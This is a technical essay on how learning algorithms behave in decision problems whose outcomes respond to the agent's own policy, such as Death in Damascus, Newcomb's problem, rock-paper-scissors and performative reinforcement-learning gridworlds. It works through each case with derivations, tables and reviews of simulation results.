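In Death in Damascus, a problem that goes back to Gibbard and Harper, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the traveller will be tomorrow, and the traveller dies if they are in the same city. If the traveller is sure to choose one city, the other would be safer.

Bell and colleagues give the traveller a reward of 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting Death, and Death picks each city with the probability that the traveller's policy gives it. If x is the probability of going to Aleppo, the expected reward is 20x(1 − x). The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average, while always choosing the same city earns 0. Both searches reach x = 1/2 in one round from any mixture.

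Their asymmetric version makes meeting Death in Aleppo less bad:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller in Aleppo | 5 | 10 |
| Traveller in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

The two mismatches still pay the same, so the table is symmetric. Aleppo is worth 10 − 5x and Damascus is worth 10x, which gives

J(x) = 20x − 15x²

Both searches use the update

new x = x(10 − 5x) / (20x − 15x²) = (2 − x) / (4 − 3x)

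Each round halves the odds of Aleppo, x / (1 − x), and then adds 1. Their distance from 2 therefore halves each round, so the odds approach 2 and x approaches 2/3.

| Round | x from 0.5 | Expected reward | x from 0.9 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 6.25 | 0.900 | 5.85 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 6.60 | 0.846 | 6.18 |
| 2 | 0.636 | 6.65 | 0.789 | 6.44 |
| 3 | 0.652 | 6.66 | 0.742 | 6.58 |

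At x = 2/3, both cities are worth 6.67, so the policy is ratifiable, and J is at its maximum. Always going to Aleppo would earn only 5. Frozen search takes the same steps as full search, so it is also guaranteed never to lower the expected reward in any round.

### A coordination game

In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the agent plays against an opponent who draws from the same policy. The agent earns 2 if both choose action a, 1 if both choose action b, and nothing if they differ. With x as the probability of a, action a is worth 2x and action b is worth 1 − x, so

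J(x) = 2x² + (1 − x)²

The payoffs are symmetric again, and both searches replace the odds of a with twice their square. Odds above 1/2 grow and odds below 1/2 shrink, which puts the dividing line at x = 1/3:

| Round | x from 0.4 | Expected reward | x from 0.3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.68 | 0.300 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.471 | 0.72 | 0.269 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.90 | 0.213 | 0.71 |
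| 3 | 0.833 | 1.42 | 0.127 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.980 | 1.92 | 0.041 | 0.92 |

When the probability of a is below 1/3, the opponent chooses a so rarely that choosing it more often mostly produces mismatches. Including the predictor's response doubles the slope but leaves it pointing toward b. Full search can therefore end with half the best reward even though the predictor responds gradually, so such failures don't require a steep predictor.

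Ratifiability does not identify the better action either. Bell and colleagues list three ratifiable policies: always a, which earns 2; always b, which earns 1; and a with probability 1/3, which earns 2/3. The mixture earns less than any other policy, yet neither player can gain by deviating alone.

Emmons and colleagues measured how often local search succeeds on randomly generated games of this kind. The games had 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions, with 100 games for each combination. On each game they ran a standard constrained optimizer and a simulated replicator dynamic 10 times each, from random starting policies. The optimizer searched for the shared policy with the highest payoff, as full search does, while the replicator compared actions against the current policy, as frozen search does. In coordination games with two players and two actions, a single run found the best known solution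 59% of the time with the optimizer and 58% with the replicator. With five players and five actions, the figures were 25% and 24%.

Restarting helped much more than changing the method. The best of 10 runs found the best known solution in at least 87% of games at every size. A search that compares whole policies can also avoid the trap. The grid search in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* behaved optimally in the coordination game and in both versions of Death in Damascus.

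### Rock-paper-scissors with costly losses

Bell and colleagues also consider rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The payoff table is not symmetric, because swapping the two players' moves turns a win into a loss.

The agent wins exactly as often as it loses, since both players use the same probabilities. Each win and loss together cost 9, so the agent does best to avoid both. If r, p and s are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, then

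J = −9(rp + ps + sr)

Uniform mixing earns −3, the lowest expected reward of any policy. It is also the only ratifiable policy, because it makes all three moves equally good. An agent that always plays the same move earns 0, because every game is a draw, but no such policy is ratifiable. Against an opponent who always plays rock, for example, paper would earn 1.

Both searches below add 10 to every payoff to avoid negative weights. Full search behaves like frozen search on the averaged table, where every draw pays 0 and every mismatch pays −4.5 before the 10 is added. On that table, the best move is the one the opponent is most likely to play, so the search converges on whichever move starts with the highest probability. Frozen search uses the real payoffs and favours the move that beats the opponent's likely choice.

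| Rounds | Full search: rock, paper, scissors | Expected reward | Frozen search: rock, paper, scissors | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | −2.97 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | −2.97 |
| 5 | 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | −2.75 | 0.27, 0.55, 0.18 | −2.66 |
| 10 | 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 | −1.46 | 0.01, 0.52, 0.47 | −2.28 |
| 14 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.02 | −0.27 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.99 | −0.06 |

Full search passes 99% rock in round 16 and continues toward always playing it. Frozen search moves from rock to paper to scissors, and then rock overtakes scissors in round 46. By then the probability of paper is so small that paper takes more than 1,000 further rounds to overtake rock. The search stays near each later move for even longer. With ordinary floating-point numbers, however, the probability of scissors would soon round to exactly zero, and the run would end at always playing paper.

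Both searches move away from uniform mixing unless they start exactly there. Near uniform mixing, each round of full search multiplies the policy's distance from it by about 1.21. Each round of frozen search multiplies that distance by about 1.30 and rotates the policy around uniform mixing, toward the move that beats the one it currently plays most often.

*Game dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Viossat, 2012) describes the same behaviour for the continuous-time replicator dynamic. If a loss is larger than a win, every path that starts with a mixture of all three moves, except uniform mixing itself, approaches a cycle along the edges of the space of policies. The average of the policy over time does not settle either, but approaches a triangular path. When a loss is ten times as large as a win, each corner of the triangle gives the three moves shares of about 90%, 9% and 1%.

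Frozen search stays near a single move for longer and longer here, so nearly all rounds come to earn close to 0, far more than the −3 of the only ratifiable policy. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) recounts a similar result for a family of three-player games, in which players who cycle can earn far more than at the equilibrium. A search that never settles is therefore not always worse than one that reaches a ratifiable policy.

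### What value-based learners do

An epsilon-greedy learner that keeps exploring cannot converge in Death in Damascus. It could only converge to choosing between the cities with a fair coin, but it always chooses one city with probability 1 − ε. Death can therefore predict its choice almost perfectly. With an exploration rate of 1%, the learner earns about 0.2 on average, compared with 5 for the fair coin.

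In the asymmetric version, the conditions on long-run shares of actions rule out a lasting mixture, because always choosing Aleppo earns 5 and always choosing Damascus earns 0. They also rule out choosing Damascus nearly all the time, since Aleppo would look better both when tried occasionally and when chosen every time. If the shares converge and exploration fades in the ordinary way, the learner must go to Aleppo in nearly every trial. It then earns about 5, less than the 6.67 available.

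Softmax learners can mix, and Bell and colleagues tested them on the asymmetric version. In the symmetric version, it would be hard to tell whether a learner had learned the fair coin or was mixing evenly only because its temperature was high. They set the temperature after n steps to 1/nᶜ, so a larger exponent c means faster cooling. They counted a run as converged to the mixed policy if, after 5,000 steps, the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more. This is between 5, the value of Aleppo to a traveller who always goes there, and 6.67, its value at the optimum.

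They ran the experiment 20,000 times for each exponent that was a multiple of 0.025. The learners converged reliably when their temperature fell slowly enough. The graph of the success rate bends sharply at an exponent of 0.5, so the researchers did 510,000 runs for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, and concluded that the bend was real. Sampling error may explain it. When a learner averages n rewards, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. With an exponent above 0.5, the temperature falls faster than the error, so chance differences between the estimates can increasingly decide which city the learner prefers.

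In rock-paper-scissors with a large penalty for losing, Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooled softmax learners never converge. They could not prove it, but in five runs with learners that averaged past rewards and used a temperature of 1/log t at step t, the probability of rock kept changing. Five runs of an epsilon-greedy learner with a 1% exploration rate also switched from move to move, with each cycle longer than the last. The researchers believe, also without proof, that even the long-run share of each move fails to converge in this case. The cycling reduces the epsilon-greedy learner's reward only slightly, because at any moment its policy is nearly certain to play one move, which gives an expected reward of about −0.09.

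Game theorists have studied such cycles since 1964, when Lloyd Shapley found a game in which fictitious play never reaches the equilibrium. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponents' past moves. Bell and colleagues note that this method resembles value-based learning. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a repeating sequence of moves is stable under a continuous form of fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic. The same cycles can therefore persist under quite different learning rules. However, the theorem covers games where each player learns separately, so it does not settle the conjectures about a single learner facing its own policy.

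### A best policy that learners move away from

The Repellor Problem, which Bell and colleagues constructed, defeats even slowly cooled softmax learners, and here they have a proof. It has three actions, arranged in a ring so that the third is followed by the first. The expected reward of action i is

π(i + 1) + 4 · 13³ · π(i) · [π(1) − 1/4] · [π(2) − 1/4] · [π(3) − 1/4]

The second part applies only if every action has a probability of at least 1/4. It gives a larger bonus to actions the policy takes more often, but every action's bonus shrinks as the policy moves away from an even mixture.

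Uniform mixing is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an expected reward of about 2.03. Suppose the probabilities drift to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The actions are then worth about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92, so a learner that compares them will take the first even more often. But the policy's expected reward has fallen to 1.98, and moving further in that direction lowers it again. Gradient ascent on the expected reward would return to uniform mixing, because it accounts for the shrinking bonus.

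The proof covers learners that explore forever, use the same learning rate for every action and respond ever more sharply to differences between their value estimates. A softmax learner responds this way as its temperature falls to zero. A value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, so uniform mixing is the only possible limit. The learner could reach it only if its three estimates became equal in the limit.

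Bell and colleagues show that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. Near uniform mixing, let d be the gap in probability between the most and least likely actions. The bonus makes the most likely action worth at least 4d more than the least likely one, and the first part of the reward can reduce this advantage by at most d. The gaps between the other two pairs of actions can each shrink by at most d on average, so the rewards push the estimates apart overall. Updating also pulls the estimates together in proportion to their existing differences, but late in training these differences are tiny compared with d. On average, the differences therefore grow whenever they are small. The rewards are also random, so chance keeps disturbing any tie. A process with this much noise and no average pull toward zero has probability zero of converging to zero.

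## Gridworlds that change in response to the policy

Performative reinforcement learning studies decision processes whose transitions and rewards depend on the policy the agent deploys. Its standard method, repeated retraining, is a form of frozen search, and on Newcomb's problem it learns to two-box. In late 2025 two groups published algorithms that follow the whole slope of the expected reward, including the part due to the environment's response. The algorithms did better than retraining in simulations with several states, but their convergence theorems do not explain these results.

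### Stable and optimal policies

The field grew out of performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for cases where a classifier's predictions change the data it later receives. Mandal and colleagues extended the idea to policies. Their examples include self-driving cars and recommender systems that change who uses them and how. Policies are harder to handle than predictions because they can also change the transitions, which gives the planner a different set of achievable outcomes in every round.

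Write V(π, π′) for the expected discounted reward of following policy π in the environment that policy π′ produces. A policy π is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it produces:

V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every policy π′

It is performatively optimal if no other policy earns more once each has changed the environment:

V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every policy π′

The second definition is ex ante optimality. In a problem with one state, the first definition, stability, coincides with strong ratifiability. In that case, V(π′, π) is proportional to the average reward of the actions, where π determines the rewards and π′ gives the weights. A policy π′ maximizes this average exactly when it uses only the actions with the highest reward, so π is stable exactly when every action it uses is best given π itself. On Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only stable policy,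 while always one-boxing is optimal. With several states, a stable policy has to meet this condition only in the states it can reach.

Mandal and colleagues cite Bell and colleagues as the nearest earlier work, but say that the earlier setting has no notion of equilibrium. However, strongly ratifiable policies are equilibria in that setting, and both groups use Kakutani's theorem to prove that their equilibria exist.

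A one-state example from Mandal and colleagues shows a milder conflict than Newcomb's problem. If a policy takes action a with probability θ and b otherwise, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b, for a small positive ε. Action b has the higher reward whenever θ is positive, so the only stable policy always takes b and gets 1/2. The expected reward is 1/2 + εθ − 2εθ², which reaches its maximum of 1/2 + ε/8 at θ = 1/4. The action part of its slope is −2εθ, and frozen search follows this down to θ = 0. The environment's response adds ε(1 − 2θ) to the slope, and the two parts cancel at θ = 1/4.

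Forecasting has a similar gap. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, a forecaster that influences what it forecasts can usually find a prediction that becomes accurate when announced, but this prediction may score arbitrarily badly.

### Repeated retraining

In each round of repeated retraining, the learner deploys a policy, the environment responds, and the learner observes the resulting rewards and transitions. It then finds the best policy for that environment, treating it as fixed, and deploys that policy in the next round. The frozen searches in the earlier sections took one small step per round, whereas this one solves the whole planning problem each time.

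On Newcomb's problem, retraining therefore reaches two-boxing in one round. On Death in Damascus, retraining never settles unless it starts at an even mixture. If the traveller is more likely to go to Aleppo, the best reply is to go to Damascus for certain. Death then goes to Damascus, so the best reply becomes Aleppo, and the policy alternates forever.

Mandal and colleagues prevent such cycles by adding a penalty. They describe a policy by its occupancies, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state, and subtract λ/2 times the sum of their squares from the objective. The penalty favours policies that spread their actions and makes them change less from round to round. In Death in Damascus with rewards of 10 and 0, treating each trial as complete in itself, one round of penalized retraining gives

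new x − 1/2 = −(10/λ)(x − 1/2)

where x is the probability of going to Aleppo and the result is cut off at 0 or 1. If λ is above 10, the policy converges to the even mixture. With λ = 20, it moves from x = 1 to 0.25, then 0.625, then 0.438. If λ is below 10, each round overshoots by more than the last, until the policy is again alternating between the two cities.

The convergence theorem asks for a much larger penalty. Let S be the number of states, and let ε_r and ε_p limit how much the rewards and transitions change per unit of change in the occupancies. Repeated retraining converges to a policy that is stable for the penalized objective if

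λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

In Death in Damascus this requires λ above 240, although any λ above 10 is enough for convergence. On a grid of 64 cells with a discount factor of 0.9, λ would have to be more than about 61 million times (2ε_r + 320ε_p). Mandal and colleagues also prove convergence for a version that takes only one gradient step per round, but on the same grid the theorem would require ε_p below about 0.00000002.

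On Newcomb's problem with payoffs of 10 and 5, the theorem again requires a penalty λ above 240. Penalized retraining then settles near p = 0.49, where p is the probability of one-boxing. The policy earns about 7.45, compared with 5 from always two-boxing, but only because such a large penalty forces it close to a coin toss. Mandal and colleagues bound the distance between the policy that retraining finds and the optimal one. This bound shrinks to zero as the environment becomes less sensitive to the policy, but an environment with a predictor that reads the policy exactly is very sensitive to it.

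One test of retraining uses a gridworld, a simple maze in which an actor moves from a start cell to a goal. A learner, called the principal, chooses the direction of each move, and one or more followers can override it by majority vote. The penalty is 0.01 for ordinary cells, 0.02 for some others and 0.5 for hazards, and a follower that intervenes receives a further penalty of 0.05. The followers plan with altered maps of the grid, so they sometimes disagree with the principal about the best direction. They read the principal's policy, estimate the value of each of their own actions and choose by softmax, with a parameter β that sets how sharply they react to differences in value.

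With λ = 1, retraining did not converge when the followers reacted very sharply (β = 200). With β = 10, it converged only for large enough λ, and faster as λ grew. When the principal had to estimate the environment from sampled trajectories, more trajectories brought it closer to the stable policy. But each round's data came only from the policy it had just deployed, so it could learn little about moves that this policy rarely made.

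This kind of retraining can happen without anyone intending it. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) considers an agent that refits its world model to the data its last policy generated, then plans with the new model. This loop has the same structure, because the rewards and transitions the agent plans with depend on its earlier policy. The paper leaves open whether the loop converges.

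### The performative policy gradient

Basu and colleagues aim for the optimal policy instead. Their theorem, from December 2025 and revised in February 2026, gives the slope of the expected reward with respect to the policy parameters as the average, over histories, of

Σ γᵗ { A(s, a) [∇ log π(a | s) + ∇ log P(s′ | s, a)] + ∇ r(s, a) }

The sum runs over time steps t. At each step, s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state, and P and r are the transition probabilities and rewards under the current policy. The advantage A(s, a) is the value of action a minus the policy's average value in that state. The term with log π is the classical policy gradient, which weights each action by its advantage. The term with log P accounts for changes in the transition probabilities, and the last term accounts for changes in the rewards.

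On Newcomb's problem with one state and no later rewards, the pieces are as follows:

| Action | Probability | Advantage | Slope of log π | Slope of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | p | −5(1 − p) | 1/p | 10 |
| Two-boxing | 1 − p | 5p | −1/(1 − p) | 10 |

For each row, we multiply the probability, the advantage and the slope of log π. Adding the rows gives −5(1 − p) − 5p = −5. Both rewards rise by 10 per unit of p, so the reward term is +10 whatever the agent does. There are no transitions, so the total is −5 + 10 = +5, the correct value.

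The transition term needs more care. Suppose the model treats "full" and "empty" as states, and each trial begins with a transition to "full" with probability p. The rewards in each state are now constant, so the +10 must come from the transition term. But the agent has not yet made a choice when the box is filled, so the advantage is zero, and the formula taken literally gives only −5. The same problem arises in general because the probabilities of the possible next states always sum to 1. The slope of log P therefore averages to zero for any given state and action, and multiplying it by a number that depends only on that state and action leaves the average at zero.

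The remedy is to multiply the slope of log P by a value that depends on the state the agent reaches. A full box is worth 15 − 5p on average and an empty one 5 − 5p. With these values, the transition term is p(15 − 5p)/p − (1 − p)(5 − 5p)/(1 − p) = 10, and the total is +5 again. The algorithm that Basu and colleagues built on the theorem in effect does this, because it replaces the advantage with the return the agent actually obtained, minus an estimate of the average, and that return depends on which state came next.

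### The gridworld comparison

Basu and colleagues tested the algorithm on the gridworld described above, with 64 cells, one follower and a discount factor of 0.9. Each cell of the follower's map had a 0.7 chance of matching the principal's. The follower immediately responded in full to each new policy. Every method collected 100 trajectories per iteration and ran for 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds. One version of the new algorithm added an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. The comparison included both ordinary repeated retraining from samples and mixed delayed repeated retraining, a variant that reuses data from earlier deployments and was designed for environments that respond gradually.

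| Method | Aims for | Approximate final return |
|---|---|---|
| Performative policy gradient | Optimal policy | 18 |
| Performative policy gradient with entropy bonus | Optimal policy | 11 |
| Mixed delayed repeated retraining | Stable policy | 5 |
| Repeated retraining from samples | Stable policy | 0 |

Ordinary retraining settled almost at once, and the occupancies of its successive policies differed by less than 10⁻¹⁴. The two versions of the new algorithm were still changing by about 10⁻² per iteration at the end. They took roughly 11 seconds of computing time per iteration, compared with 13 for ordinary retraining and 24 for the delayed variant. In a separate test of 100 iterations, a learning rate of 0.5 reached the highest return, about 4, but varied much more between runs than the rate of 0.1 used in the main comparison.

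These returns are hard to interpret. Every cell in the gridworld gives a negative reward, so no discounted sum of the stated rewards can be positive, let alone 18. The entropy bonus could lift a return above zero, but the version that scored highest didn't have one. The ranking of the methods is therefore better evidence than the size of the gaps between them. The experiment also didn't include the optimal policy for comparison, so it cannot show how close any method came to it.

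The convergence theorem leaves the same question open. For one class of environments, it guarantees that the best policy found during training falls short of the optimum by at most an arbitrarily small amount plus a constant times 1/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so this leftover error is about as large as the range of possible returns. The bound for general smooth environments is looser, with an error that grows as 1/(1 − γ)². Basu and colleagues note that the error vanishes if the environment stops responding to the policy. They suggest that some error of this kind may be unavoidable in performative reinforcement learning, but have not proved it.

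This particular class of environments also differs from a policy-reading predictor because it responds to the policy's parameters themselves, not just to the action probabilities they produce. The policy is a softmax over parameters, one for each state and action, and the reward for an action is proportional to its parameter. Adding the same positive number to every parameter in a state raises the rewards but leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so a policy-reading predictor would make the same prediction as before.

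### Estimating the slope by perturbing the policy

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the same slope without a formula for the environment's response. They shift the original policy slightly in a random direction and by the same amount in the opposite direction, then measure the expected reward of both shifted policies. The difference in reward, divided by the distance between the two policies, estimates the slope in that direction, and averaging over many directions gives the whole gradient. Each direction must raise some action probabilities in a state and lower others by the same total, so that the state's probabilities still sum to 1.

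On Newcomb's problem, the policy can only move toward or away from one-boxing, so the method just compares two values of p, as described earlier. It estimates the total slope of +5 without separating the −5 from the +10.

After each estimate, the method finds the action with the steepest upward slope in each state and moves the policy a fixed fraction of the way toward it, keeping a small minimum probability on every other action. Chen and Huang set the fraction to 1% and the minimum to 0.001. On Newcomb's problem, with exact evaluations and a starting value of p = 0.5, these settings bring p to about 0.99 after 401 iterations.

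Chen and Huang prove that the method reaches the optimal policy to any desired precision in a polynomial number of evaluations, under four conditions:

- Rewards and transitions change at a limited rate as the policy changes.
- Their slopes also change at a limited rate.
- Every policy visits every state for at least some minimum share of the discounted time.
- The objective includes an entropy bonus, with a weight λ large enough to outweigh the environment's response.

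Under the last condition, any policy where the slope is zero in every permitted direction is optimal, so the search cannot get stuck at a suboptimal policy. Increasing λ helps only if the transitions are already insensitive enough to the policy, because λ also increases one of the terms it has to outweigh.

The simulation had 5 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and λ = 0.5. The reward for an action equalled the probability with which the policy took it, and an action was more likely to lead to states where the policy favoured that same action. Both the new method and repeated retraining started from a policy that gave each action probability 1/4. Retraining never changed this policy, because it is stable, while the new method improved the expected reward both with and without the entropy bonus.

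The rewards here are similar to those of the coordination game in the previous section. If an agent earns 1 whenever its action matches a second draw from its own policy, its average reward for an action is the probability that the policy takes that action. Without the bonus, the even mixture earns 0.25 per step, or 5 in total, while always taking the same action earns 20. With the bonus, the even mixture totals about 18.9, and the best policy, which takes one action about 92% of the time, totals about 20.6. Retraining would probably have failed from a different starting policy too, because in a one-state version with the same reward and bonus, it returns to the even mixture from every starting policy.

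The even mixture is a difficult start for the new method too. All four actions are equally good and equally likely there, so the true slope is zero in every direction, although the policy is not optimal. The theorem rules out such a point, so the simulation must not satisfy the theorem's last condition. Substituting the simulation's numbers confirms this, and no value of λ would satisfy the condition. The method probably escaped because its steps have a fixed size. Even a rounding difference between the estimated slopes is enough to move the policy 1% of the way toward some action, and after that the true slope determines the direction of the steps.

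### What each method has to know

The methods differ in how much they need to know about the environment, and this determines which part of the slope they can use:

| Method | What it needs | Slope on Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | Rewards and transitions under the current policy | −5 |
| Basu and colleagues | Also how both change with the parameters | −5 + 10 |
| Chen and Huang | The average reward of each altered policy | +5 |

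The algorithm by Basu and colleagues requires as input the form of the environment's response to the policy. The slopes of log P and r have simple formulas for the class of environments in their theorem. A follower that plans its own moves falls outside that class, and the appendix on the gridworld does not give the slopes used in the experiment. Someone applying the algorithm to Newcomb's problem would first have to supply or estimate the predictor's rule.

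Chen and Huang replace this knowledge with extensive testing. In their simulation, each iteration evaluated 1,000 random directions twice, so 401 iterations took about 800,000 evaluations to adjust a policy with 15 free parameters. They calculated the expected rewards exactly. A learner estimating them from trials would need far more testing, because the perturbations were tiny. With the same perturbation size on Newcomb's problem at p = 1/2, the two perturbed policies differ in expected reward by only 0.0007, while a single trial's payoff has a standard deviation of about 5.6. Reducing the standard error to the size of the difference would take about 125 million trials of each policy. Comparing p = 0.4 with p = 0.6, where the expected rewards differ by 1, would take about 60 trials of each. The larger perturbation introduces no error here because the expected reward is linear in p, but it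 would if the reward were curved.

The predictor must read each altered policy, as in the noisy searches against a threshold predictor. If it reads only the unaltered one, the estimated slope is −5 and the method becomes frozen search.

Unlike the small worked cases, the simulations include sequences of decisions, responses that depend on another agent's own planning and, in the gridworld, slopes estimated from samples. They support the claim that following the whole slope can beat retraining outside problems with a single choice. But none of them includes a Newcomb predictor, and none of the algorithms uses expectation-maximization. The follower in the gridworld reads the principal's policy as a predictor would, but it acts on its own interests and can change the principal's moves during the episode. Its response therefore changes the transitions, and the transition term is the part of Basu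 and colleagues' formula that needs the correction described above. Newcomb's problem with "full" and "empty" as states would directly test that term, since its correct value there is +10 at every p.
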